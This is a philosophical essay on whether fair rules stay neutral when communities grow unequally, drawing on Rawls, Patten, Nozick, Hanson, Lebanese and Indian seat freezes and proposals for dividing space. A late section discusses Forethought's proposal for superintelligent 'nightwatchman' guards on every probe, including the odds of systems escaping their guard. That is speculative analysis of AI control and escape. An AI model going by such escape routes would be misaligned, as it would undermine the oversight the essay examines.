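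## Whether fair rules with unequal results are neutral

A community that needs only one valley may lose nothing it values when its neighbours outgrow it, and still think that the rules favoured those neighbours from the start. Defenders of the free-association framework usually answer that the same rules apply to everyone and prescribe no way of life. Whether this makes the rules neutral depends on what neutrality requires, which philosophers dispute.

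Suppose three communities live under the same rules: anyone may leave, nobody may use force, and every adult has one vote in a common government. The first consists of 100 celibates who, like the Shakers, depend on recruits. The second is a nearby village of 300 adults. In each generation, the celibates attract enough villagers to replace four-fifths of their own members, yet the village's population stays the same even after losing those recruits. The third community, the doublers, starts with 100 adults and doubles every generation, about as fast as the Amish.

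| Generations | Celibates | Village | Doublers | Doublers' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 300 | 400 | 52% |
| 4 | 41 | 300 | 1,600 | 82% |
| 5 | 33 | 300 | 3,200 | 91% |
| 10 | 11 | 300 | 102,400 | 99.7% |

*Number of adults in three communities under the same rules.*

### Aim and effect

In Lecture V of *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. A state has neutrality of aim if it does nothing intended to favour one view of the good life. Neutrality of effect is much more demanding, because the state must not make any view more likely to win followers unless it takes steps to cancel that influence.

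Rawls thinks a just state can be neutral in its aims but not in its effects. Any set of basic institutions will influence which ways of life last, and he considers it futile to try to counteract or even measure all of these influences. Some ways of life fail because they require injustice, such as slavery. Others are legal but can't attract enough people. A religion that survives only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will decline once it loses that power. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Rawls holds that no society has room for every valuable way of life. He accepts that we may regret some of the losses, but denies that a loss is in itself an injustice to anyone.

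For Rawls, the rules would be unjustly biased if, for example, only individualistic ways of life could last under them and unjust conditions had caused this. He also asks why numbers should be the measure of success. By his standard the village does well, since ten generations later it still has 300 people living as they wish. The celibates have nearly disappeared, but they have suffered no injustice unless something unfair reduced their numbers. The rules are neutral in aim as long as nobody adopted them to help the doublers.

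Fair rules with unequal results are clearly not neutral in effect if success means having more followers. But the political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), separates how popular a way of life is from how easily people can live it. He adapts this distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The villagers can live their way of life as easily as ever, but eleven celibates may be too few to maintain their buildings and nurse their old members. So the rules affect the two groups differently, although both have lost nearly all of their share of the population.

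Nozick argues that whether a rule is neutral depends on why it exists. In "The Nonneutral State", a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers the objection that even a minimal state isn't neutral, because enforcing contracts and forbidding theft leaves some people better off than others. He replies that a ban on rape also benefits some people more than others, and it would be absurd for potential rapists to call it biased. In his view, a rule's unequal benefits don't make it non-neutral if the rule has an independent justification and people adopted or kept it for that reason.

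This is a good defence of the rule against force, which also protects eleven celibates who could never defend themselves. It is less help with the other common rules, because respecting everyone's rights doesn't settle whether votes should go by headcount or who should get unclaimed land. A founder who chooses one answer because it will help the doublers can't justify that choice by those rights.

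### Equal help and equal hindrance

Raz and the philosopher Richard Arneson have both criticized neutrality, and Arneson called one of his essays on liberal neutrality "an autopsy". A central problem is that judging a state by its intentions counts too many policies as neutral. Patten, drawing on Arneson, imagines legislators who establish an official church without caring whether its teachings are true. They do it only because they expect people to obey a government backed by the majority's religion. Neither their aim nor their reason favours any religion, yet the state plainly treats one religion better than the others.

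The same could happen with growth. Suppose the common government wants more taxpayers, so it pays parents a bonus for every birth. The doublers receive a great deal and the celibates nothing, even though the government isn't trying to spread the doublers' way of life.

By contrast, judging a state by its effects is too strict, since almost every policy fails that test. Even basic freedoms fail it, because they make it harder for a dull way of life to keep its members than if the law forbade them to leave. Patten therefore proposes a third standard, *neutrality of treatment*, which compares how much the state helps or hinders each way of life. A philanthropist who gives two projects equal sums treats them equally in this sense, even if one succeeds and the other fails. Achieving equal results would require giving them different sums.

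He describes several ways for a state to treat people equally. It can stay out of their pursuits, provide things that nearly everyone needs (such as a fire service), or help different groups in different but comparable ways. A special tax on lacrosse would treat people unequally even if lacrosse fans paid it without playing any less and the government spent the money on something useful, such as schools.

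By this standard the basic rules are neutral, because they give all three communities the same freedom to recruit, have children and leave. The birth bonus isn't neutral unless the celibates get something comparable, perhaps a grant for training new members. Ordinary schools are a harder case because the celibates pay for them and have no children to send. Patten counts schools as useful to nearly everyone, though he admits they are a less pure example than fire services. The celibates do benefit from the schools having educated every adult they recruit.

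Patten bases the requirement on people's interest in living by the values they actually hold. He thinks fairness gives the state a strong reason to respect that interest equally, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it. He also sees no reason to extend neutrality to a way of life that denies other people the same opportunity. If the doublers kept their children from leaving, for example, they would have little basis for demanding equal treatment of that practice.

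Equal treatment does little to help the last eleven celibates. In one of Patten's own examples, a town opens a field to any sport, but too few residents like cricket to ever get a game together. The town has still treated the cricket fans neutrally, even though the field is useless to them. The celibates' freedom to recruit may become just as useless.

Raz argues that people can't be autonomous without an adequate range of valuable options, so the state should sometimes support options that would otherwise disappear. Patten replies that modern liberal societies normally have far more options than anyone needs, and that Raz later seemed to agree. Patten's reply is reasonable for a large modern city, but it may not be true after ten generations of selection. Raz's argument also concerns how many good ways of life remain open to people, so a community could lose most of its share of the population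 without giving the state any reason to act.

Support of this kind could be cheap. If the celibates' house needed $100,000 a year, the doublers could pay for it with less than a dollar each. Patten similarly thinks that a small subsidy that saves opera from vanishing would be slightly unfair to people who don't care for opera but could still be justified.

### When the founders know the result

Rawls's case against neutrality of effect rests partly on how hard it is to trace the influence of institutions. In this example, that influence is easy to calculate. Founders who saw the table before adopting the rules would know that the doublers would have a majority of votes after two generations. They would also know that they couldn't wait and correct the rules later. If amendments required three-quarters of the vote, the celibates and villagers could block any change until the fourth generation,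 and after that the doublers could change the rules as they liked.

The founders have to answer for a lopsided result, even one they foresaw but didn't intend, if other rules would have protected everyone's rights just as well and led to a more even result. People often accept that foreseeing a harm is different from intending it. For example, a city that builds a road knows that some people will die on it but doesn't want them to. Residents would still rightly blame the city if it had passed over a safer road that was equally useful and no more expensive.

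This seems to me the most serious version of the complaint against the framework, and it succeeds in part. Because the founders know what the rules will do, they need a good reason to choose them. But this knowledge doesn't show that they could have chosen neutral rules, because the alternatives have foreseeable winners too. A cap on births would hold back people who think that God commands large families. Reserving land for the founders' heirs would favour whoever happened to be there first. If the founders make no rule about unclaimed land, it will go to whoever moves fastest.

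Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because the founders may be wrong about which ways of life are worth having, and later generations would be unable to correct the mistake.

### People who didn't choose

Defenders of the framework can reply that the doublers won through free choices, since each couple chose to have children and each adult chose to stay. Nozick makes a similar argument about money. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, but the fans chose to pay him, and people who stayed at home have everything they had before.

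That last point holds for the village's fields, which the doublers have not touched, but not for votes. A villager's vote is one of 500 at the start and one of about 102,700 ten generations later. Villagers still have their votes, but other people's choices have left each vote with almost no influence.

Nozick denies that being affected by a decision always gives someone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on it. This argument is convincing when the decision belongs to one person, but much less so for a common government that can tax the villagers or change the rules on leaving.

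The doublers' children didn't choose their community either. They can choose as adults, but only if they know about the alternatives and could earn a living elsewhere. Rawls would let strict religious groups live apart from modern culture, but would require their children to learn that leaving a religion is not a crime. He also wants their schooling to prepare them to support themselves. He admits that this education may draw some children towards liberal values, and accepts this with regret.

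If the lessons led 30% of each generation to leave, the doublers would grow by 40% per generation instead of 100%. After ten generations they would number about 2,900 instead of 102,400. The doublers could fairly say that the schooling rule is not neutral in its effect, although its purpose is to let children choose.

If the founders had chosen other rules, different couples would have met and had different children, so almost none of the people alive ten generations later would have been born. A woman in that generation whose life is worth living can't easily say that the rules made her worse off, because under other rules she wouldn't have existed. Philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call this the *non-identity problem*.

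She might still have a complaint about how she fares compared with people of her own time. If she is drawn to a celibate life and the last house has closed, she has less chance to live by her values than her neighbours have to live by theirs. Most people alive then would have no such complaint, since their parents were doublers who taught them to like that way of life. Their contentment is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence that the founders chose well, because the celibates' successors would probably have been content too if the celibates had somehow prevailed.

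### Equal shares of what?

Patten defines neutrality of effects "relative to an appropriate baseline", and we also need a baseline to judge whether two communities have received equal help. Suppose that after five generations the common government decides to divide some unclaimed land equally. It must first decide who or what will receive an equal share.

| Equal shares for each... | Celibates | Village | Doublers |
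|---|---|---|---|
| living adult | 0.9% | 8.5% | 90.6% |
| founding member | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| community | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| lineage | 7% | 68% | 25% |

*Share of the land each community would get after five generations.*

Giving a share for each living adult rewards communities for growing, and would reward them even more if they could copy their members. Giving a share for each founding member rewards whoever now holds the founders' claims. This benefits the celibates, whose founders could leave their claims to the house, but gives nothing to anyone who arrives later and starts a new community.

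Giving each community an equal share rewards splitting. If the 3,200 doublers divided into 32 communities of 100, they would hold 32 of the 34 shares, or 94%, more than they would get by headcount. The villagers could respond by splitting too, but people who value living in one large community would have to break it up or accept less land.

Allocating shares by lineage favours families that have survived without multiplying. The celibate founders left no descendants, so only 400 of the 500 original lineages remain, 300 from the village and 100 from the doublers. If the village's lineages are all about the same size, the celibates get their 7% only because they were born into village families.

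Supporters of each method can call it equal treatment, but the methods produce different winners and aren't equally good for every purpose. Headcount is the obvious choice for police protection and schools, because a tenth child needs them as much as an only child does and had no say in how many siblings to have. Headcount is harder to defend for land, because land is limited and dividing it per person means that parents who have more children leave less for other people's children.

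### Accepting what selection produces

Hanson sees less to regret in all this. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander feared that competition would eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value to survive. Hanson answered him in the Overcoming Bias post *Earth a Status Report*. He thinks competition deserves credit for nearly everything that has gone right in the history of life, and that human lives so far have on average been worth living.

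He therefore accepts modest changes in what his descendants care about. He wouldn't find it terrible if they came to communicate mostly by text and few of them still enjoyed music. He is more afraid of a single power strong enough to stop such changes, which might decay, destroy civilization or forbid it to expand.

The changes may not be modest. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson himself predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants will simply and knowingly value having more descendants. He calls this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know", though he has grown used to it. He says people can pursue their current values instead of competing, but they must then accept that people like them will become a shrinking fraction of the future.

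In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports an exchange on this question between two people he calls Katja and Robin. Robin points out that values concerning family, work and religion have already changed a great deal. Katja thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Both could be right, because past changes left a lot that earlier people would have recognized as good, such as friendship and the love of children, but a future in which people valued only their number of descendants might not.

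In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson presents selection as a guide to means, and doesn't quite claim that whatever wins is good. He argues that someone who wants a thing to outlast her by centuries has to connect it to something that will itself last, and that natural selection is our best account of what lasts. On Overcoming Bias, he phrased this advice as "To Love Something, Mix It With Life". But he also expects people who follow it to have trouble telling this means from their ultimate ends.

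One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that predicting what people will do doesn't establish what they should do. Economists who think price controls are harmful don't start recommending them because voters like them. Hanson replied that the same objection applies to any claim about what is good. That reply seems too quick, because someone who says happiness is good is at least pointing to something people want for its own sake, while a long line of descendants might be happy or miserable.

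A community's growth shows that its customs suited the conditions in which it grew but, as Hayek granted, not that they are good. Another comment suggested that a morality's success is evidence that it is true, as it would be for physics. The comparison fails because a belief about where a cliff ends helps people survive by being true, while a belief that God wants large families helps its holders multiply whether or not it is true.

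Hanson's stronger argument is that selection also gave us the values we would use to condemn its results. That is a reason to hold those values with some humility. But the origin of an ability doesn't determine what people can discover with it. Selection also gave people the ability to do mathematics, and they use it to prove theorems that never helped anyone have children.

A reader of Overcoming Bias proposed that people "domesticate Darwin" by using selection to discover what works without assuming that whatever wins is good. Another reader replied that domesticated wheat lasts only as long as farmers keep growing it. Limits on selection among communities would also last only while people enforced them, and after four generations the doublers would have enough votes to repeal them.

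## Fixed shares and limits on growth

The fast-growing communities could repeal a limit on growth because growing had given them more votes. Founders who expected this might fix what each community owns before any of them starts to grow, so that a larger population wouldn't entitle a community to more land.

Suppose they divide 1,000 hectares equally among the 500 original adults. The doublers and the celibates get 200 hectares each, and the village gets 600. After three generations, 800 doublers live on the same 200 hectares. Each has a quarter of a hectare, an eighth of what their great-grandparents had, while the villagers still have two hectares each. The doublers are 70% of the population but own a fifth of the land. If the government had redivided the land by headcount every generation, each villager would have only 0.87 hectares, and the village would have lost more than half its land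 because of the doublers' large families.

Under fixed shares, then, a community that grows has less for each member, but the couple who have an extra child may not bear that loss themselves. If the doublers farm in common, the child leaves slightly less for all 800 of them, and the largest families become a larger part of the community. If each family instead splits its plot among its own children, the loss stays within the family, though it falls mainly on the children.

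Fixed shares also reward communities for shrinking, because each remaining member has more land. After ten generations, the last 11 celibates would have 18 hectares each, while the doublers, if they had kept doubling, would have about 20 square metres each. Hunger would have stopped them long before then, and the people who went hungry would not have chosen the size of their families' plots or the rule that fixed it.

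### Four ways that shares still shift

The simplest way is to buy land. If everyone else sells a patient community 0.5% of their remaining land each year, the community owns half of that land after about 140 years. Making owners wait before they can sell may not help much. In 1887 the United States began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots, which the owners generally could not sell for 25 years. From 1906, Congress let officials lift the restriction early. By 1934, Native American land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million. Most of the loss was land the government had declared surplus after handing out the plots, but owners also sold or lost many millions of acres of their plots.

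A creed's followers can also gain land by converting landowners. If each adult owns a share, each convert adds one without anyone having to buy it. If the community owns the land instead, people who leave can't take any with them, which makes leaving harder. But in a village of 100 that owns its land in common and decides by majority vote, 51 converts control all the land.

A third way is seizure. After five generations the doublers have 91% of the votes and 20% of the land, and a common government elected by headcount could tax or confiscate the other 80%. On a larger scale, the online essay *On owning galaxies* mocks the idea that today's company shares will one day buy galaxies, because its author doubts that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. A reply argues that their survival is one of several possibilities, since companies are training AI to follow a specification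 and have little reason to build one that redistributes all wealth as it thinks best. Neither side can be confident, because a fixed share of the stars would have to outlast every government that now exists.

Finally, fixed shares cover only what the founders divided. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so even a perfect and permanent division of Earth would leave nearly all the energy in the solar system to whoever reached it first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty in space, but it has no rules for dividing what people find there. On US election night in November 2026, President Trump proclaimed a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law, as Dinner (2026) reports in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*.

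Countries have divided unknown territory quickly before. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, although nobody had a map of what they were dividing. The people who lived there got no share, and France, England and the Netherlands later founded colonies on both sides of the line.

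### Fixed votes in Lebanon and India

A majority can vote to take a minority's land, so a community with a fixed share of land may also need a fixed share of votes to protect it. Lebanon fixed shares of seats in parliament under a 1943 agreement, which gave Christians six seats for every five held by Muslims. The ratio was based on a 1932 census in which Christians narrowly outnumbered Muslims. Lebanon has not held an official census since, because a new count would reopen the question of how to divide the seats.

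Muslims in Lebanon had larger families than Christians, and by the 1970s they were probably a majority. Their leaders' demand for a bigger share of power was one cause of the civil war of 1975 to 1990, along with the presence of Palestinian armed groups and intervention by neighbouring states. The war killed perhaps 150,000 people. The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament, which has meant 64 each since 1992. Christians are now about a third of residents by most estimates, so they have roughly twice as many seats per head as Muslims.

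Lebanon also had to prevent people from gaining seats by conversion. The seats belong to sects, and the state registers most people at birth in their father's sect. Someone who stops believing usually stays registered. This method protects each sect's share of power but not its values, since a sect could keep all its seats after most of its members lost interest in its teachings. A free-association framework could hardly use the same method, because it would have to assign people to communities they had not chosen.

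India instead froze the representation of territories. In 1976 it stopped adjusting the number of parliamentary seats each state holds, partly so that states that reduced their birth rates would not lose influence. A 2001 amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026, which the government has scheduled for early 2027. The parliament elected in 2024 therefore still divides its seats among the states by the 1971 census.

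| | People in 1971 | People in 2011 | Seats | People per seat in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 21.3 million | 33.4 million | 20 | 1.7 million |
| Rajasthan | 25.8 million | 68.5 million | 25 | 2.7 million |

*Two Indian states under the freeze.*

If the two states divided their 45 seats by the 2011 census, Kerala would have 15 and Rajasthan 30. Politicians in the south, where birth rates fell early, see that as punishment for doing what the government asked. Politicians in the north can reply that a voter in Rajasthan shouldn't count for less because of how many children other people had.

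India's version has been much more peaceful, perhaps partly because its categories are easier to leave. Someone who moves from Rajasthan to Kerala can register to vote there and share in Kerala's extra weight. But the long freeze has made the eventual correction harder, because ending it would adjust for more than half a century of unequal growth at once, instead of moving a few seats every ten years.

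### The space plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement on space propose how to divide what lies beyond Earth. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main scenario because they feared that officials in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies.

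The plan distributes claims widely and lets people sell them. One commenter estimated each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes several qualifications. People might have to wait before selling, though the AI Futures Project considers even that somewhat paternalistic. The project also suggests releasing resources in stages (10% immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on) and giving 10% to people who have behaved altruistically. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply everywhere. Under the supplement, superintelligent AI would help work out exactly what those bans cover.

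The critic considers this future better than at least 95% of those they expect, but objects to letting people sell their claims to space. If people can trade these claims for assets on Earth, those who are rich when advanced AI arrives could end up owning most of space permanently. With more galaxies, they could also live far longer than everyone else. And if people expect space to be divided according to wealth, they have a reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose any safety rule that might delay their profits.

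The critic compares the plan to privatization in Russia. From October 1992, the government gave each of about 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange the vouchers for shares in state companies or sell them for cash. Many sold, sometimes for less than half the face value, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Russians sold their vouchers while inflation was destroying their savings. In *AI 2040*, every person receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035, so hardly anyone would need to sell a galaxy to pay for food. Also, many of the largest Russian fortunes came from shares that the state had kept, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented them. In 1995 the state borrowed from a few banks against its stakes in oil and metal companies, and the banks ended up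 with the stakes. One bank, Menatep, gained control of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million, and within two years the stock market valued Yukos at several billion.

How many people would sell is uncertain. Private wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent all of it on 20 billion galaxies, each galaxy would sell for $25,000, and one person's equal share of 2.5 galaxies would sell for about $62,000. If they spent 1% of it, that share would sell for about $620. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even of people who care only a little about their part of space. That seems right for prices today. Over a few thousand years, though, people who always want more territory would keep buying it from people who don't.

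#### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic's first proposal is to make claims inalienable, so holders couldn't sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Law already treats some property this way. Americans can't sell their future Social Security payments, and most countries ban the sale of organs.

Banning the sale of claims would stop concentration by purchase, but it would also forbid trades like the one that closed the factory farms, which is a serious drawback. A partial rule might be better. If each person could sell all but, say, a thousandth of their claim, everyone would keep something and most of the useful trades could still take place. A ban on sales also wouldn't protect against conversion. An owner who can't sell her galaxy to a church can still join the church and run the galaxy as it wishes, so the ban would give rich missionaries a stronger reason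 to recruit owners.

#### Leaving most of space for later

The critic's second proposal is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light years now. Some future competition or civic process would allocate the next shell of 1,000 light years, and so on. The first allocation would cover roughly ten million of the 10^22 stars within reach, so present wealth would influence the allocation of only a tiny fraction of them. People could also correct a bad rule between rounds, which they couldn't do if everything were allocated at once.

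The first reader to respond thought people would break this system by cloning themselves between rounds to claim more shares. The critic answered that the rules could count all clones as one entity, and that forcing other offspring to agree with their maker would violate the universal rights. These remedies are the same as those for copies' votes, and near-copies and children raise the same difficulties. Fixing the list of recipients at the start would avoid the problem but exclude everyone born later.

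Delay also means that somebody must keep people out of the unallocated shells in the meantime, or people will compete for them in the race Hanson describes. If each wait in the AI Futures Project's schedule were ten times the last, the tenth release would come after ten billion years, when the expansion of the universe would have carried most of the galaxies reachable today out of range. A trustee could send probes early to hold those galaxies, but it would then control nearly everything during the wait.

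### Limits on growth itself

A government could limit growth directly instead of fixing what a community can gain by growing. The most obvious method is a birth quota, but officials have to control what people do with their bodies to enforce one, and the record is bad. In the same year that India froze its parliamentary seats, its government began a campaign that sterilized about eight million people in twelve months, many of them under pressure. China limited most couples to one child, with exceptions, from 1980 to 2015 and enforced the rule partly through forced abortions.

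In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested a gentler version, in which each woman receives permits for about two children and may sell any she doesn't want. The celibates could then earn money by selling their permits. But if 100 celibates sold their permits to 100 doublers, the doublers could double again in that generation. Tradable permits limit the total population, but trading determines each community's share of it.

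Quotas on copying are easier to defend, because copying needs no one's body, but officials would still have to inspect private computers.

A tax can slow growth without forbidding it, provided that it falls more heavily on larger communities. Suppose two communities share all wealth, and each pays a yearly tax of *k* times its own share. The faster one, with share *s*, grows at *g* + *d* − *ks*, and the slower one at *g* − *k*(1 − *s*). The difference is

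*d* − *k*(2*s* − 1)

which falls to zero at *s* = ½ + *d*/(2*k*). With a growth advantage of two percentage points and a *k* of 10%, the faster community levels off at 60% of wealth. It then pays 6% a year and the slower one 4%. The government could refund 4% to both and get the same result from a 2% surcharge on the larger one. If *k* is no more than *d*, the faster community eventually owns nearly everything anyway. The tax has an obvious loophole, because a large community could split on paper into ten small ones. It would also discourage useful investment along with expansion for its own sake.

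A narrower ban, on pure expanders only, would spare anyone who grows for some further purpose. But inspectors would have to judge goals instead of acts, because a pure expander behaves like any patient community until it is time to stop growing. That may be possible for AIs, whose makers can train them towards particular goals and test the results, and a ban on building an AI whose only goal is to expand would restrict very few people. Applying the same law to humans would encourage majorities to accuse any large, unpopular religion of wanting only converts.

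Reserves limit growth only in certain places. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside a continent on which seven countries had made claims. No country has since tried to take territory there by force, but nobody has yet found a way to get rich there. In space, reserving one galaxy in 1,000 for communities that don't want to expand would leave everyone else 99.9% of the territory and could give communities with modest needs nearly everything they want.

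| Remedy | Protects | Officials must police | Main danger | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares that people can sell | Everyone's starting position | Theft and trespass | Slow concentration | Savers |
| Inalienable shares | Some territory for each owner | Disguised sales and leases | Loss of useful trades | Founders and small families |
| Fixed votes | A say for shrinking groups | Who belongs to which group | Resentment or war | Groups that shrink |
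| Birth quotas | Shares of population | Pregnancy | Forced sterilization and abortion | Small families |
| Copying quotas | Equal votes and human wages | Private computers | State control of computing | People who exist already |
| Tax that rises with share | A balance of wealth | Wealth and sham splits | Stagnation | Slow growers |
| Ban on pure expanders | Uses of resources besides growth | Goals | Persecution | Anyone with another aim |
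| Reserves | Small, self-contained communities | A boundary | Too little room for later generations | Communities that need little |

*What each remedy would protect and cost.*

Most of these remedies favour stationary values to some degree. Fixed votes go furthest, since they let a group keep its power after losing its members. Reserves have the best balance of advantages and drawbacks, because they guarantee a place for ways of life that don't grow and leave everyone else free to grow elsewhere. They fully satisfy Nozick's existential utopians, but do little for a utilitarian who wants every galaxy or for people who can't bear what their neighbours are doing.

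### Who could enforce the limits

A community that limits its growth will fall behind any rival that doesn't, so a limit works only if it applies to every community that could outgrow the others. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that under certain conditions this would require a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI. It could leave nearly everything to local communities, as long as it could prevent challenges to its authority.

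Bostrom reached this conclusion from two scenarios about uploads. In one, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs because that is efficient, until the economy is full of brilliant activity but nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and everything else that isn't profitable. People who wanted to keep these things could ban the creation of minds without them, or tax such minds and subsidize the others so that a sense of humour, for example, was no longer a disadvantage. Either policy would fail if some group stayed outside it, because that group would escape the ban or tax and outgrow everyone else.

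The argument is sound, but it assumes that outsiders can turn faster growth into control over the others. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, allows for two more ways to avoid that outcome. He calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the spread of farming as an example. He argues that three conditions could each, in principle, prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defences so strong that communities can ignore competitive pressure.

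Assadi then sets a minimum on the risk: if an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least the chance that none of the three occurs. Suppose someone gives a world government a 40% chance, coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance that none occurs is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. Lowering it to 5% would require about a 63% chance at each step, if the chances were equal. The true risk could be higher, since a world government might exist and do nothing about competition, or last for only a million years.

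Each condition has a weakness. A world government might form by voluntary agreement, but Assadi also considers conquest by a country whose economy suddenly outgrows the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar jump by a country that started at 15% could leave it with nearly all of it. A world government that arose this way would itself be a product of unequal growth. Carlsmith wants some limits on competition but worries about what people would do with the power to impose them.

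Coordination has worked for some problems, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Assadi expects better technology to help, such as reliable lie detection that could let leaders prove how determined they are, and AI that could help them negotiate. But one capable holdout can defeat an agreement about growth, and a community that only wants to expand has little reason to sign.

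Strong defence is the most attractive of the three for a free-association framework because it needs no ruler. It protects what a community already holds, but it can't divide unclaimed stars or stop a community from slowly converting its neighbours. It would also protect a cruel community just as well as a kind one.

#### A guard on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) tries to extend common rules to places that no government could reach in time. News of a conquest in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a fleet would need at least as long to get there. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, called the nightwatchman, that stays more powerful than anything the colonists can build. The AI Futures Project mentions the same idea in its supplement as a way to protect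 property in space. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar AI for Earth, perhaps as part of a treaty between the United States and China.

The nightwatchman would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, breaking limits on racing, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or building anything that could destroy the universe. Every probe would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. If two distant communities wanted to trade, it could check that both kept their promises. Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves, so the arrangement is close to Nozick's minimal state with an incorruptible police force.

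The guard on each star system would need to be extremely reliable. If each of 10^22 systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping its guard, about ten billion would escape. That might be tolerable if the guards were enforcing property rules, because most of the escapees would find the stars around them already occupied and defended. It would be fatal if even one escapee could trigger vacuum decay. Using many different guard designs would reduce the risk that all the guards shared one flaw, but it would also make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

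Forethought acknowledges that the guards might have to watch every large factory and audit how people use their computers. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. It also worries about locking in a bad code, and suggests that legitimate authorities could update it, for instance after a vote by everyone. But a vote by headcount would let the doublers, who multiply fastest, instruct the guards in every star system, while a code that nobody could change would bind everyone forever to the decisions of the people who first wrote it. A code that protected existing shares and the right to leave from any later vote, but let people amend the rest, would reduce both dangers, though it would make the founders' choice of shares permanent.

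Forethought also suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. It thinks most lives may come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But communities within each galaxy could then start to outgrow one another again, with most of history still to come.
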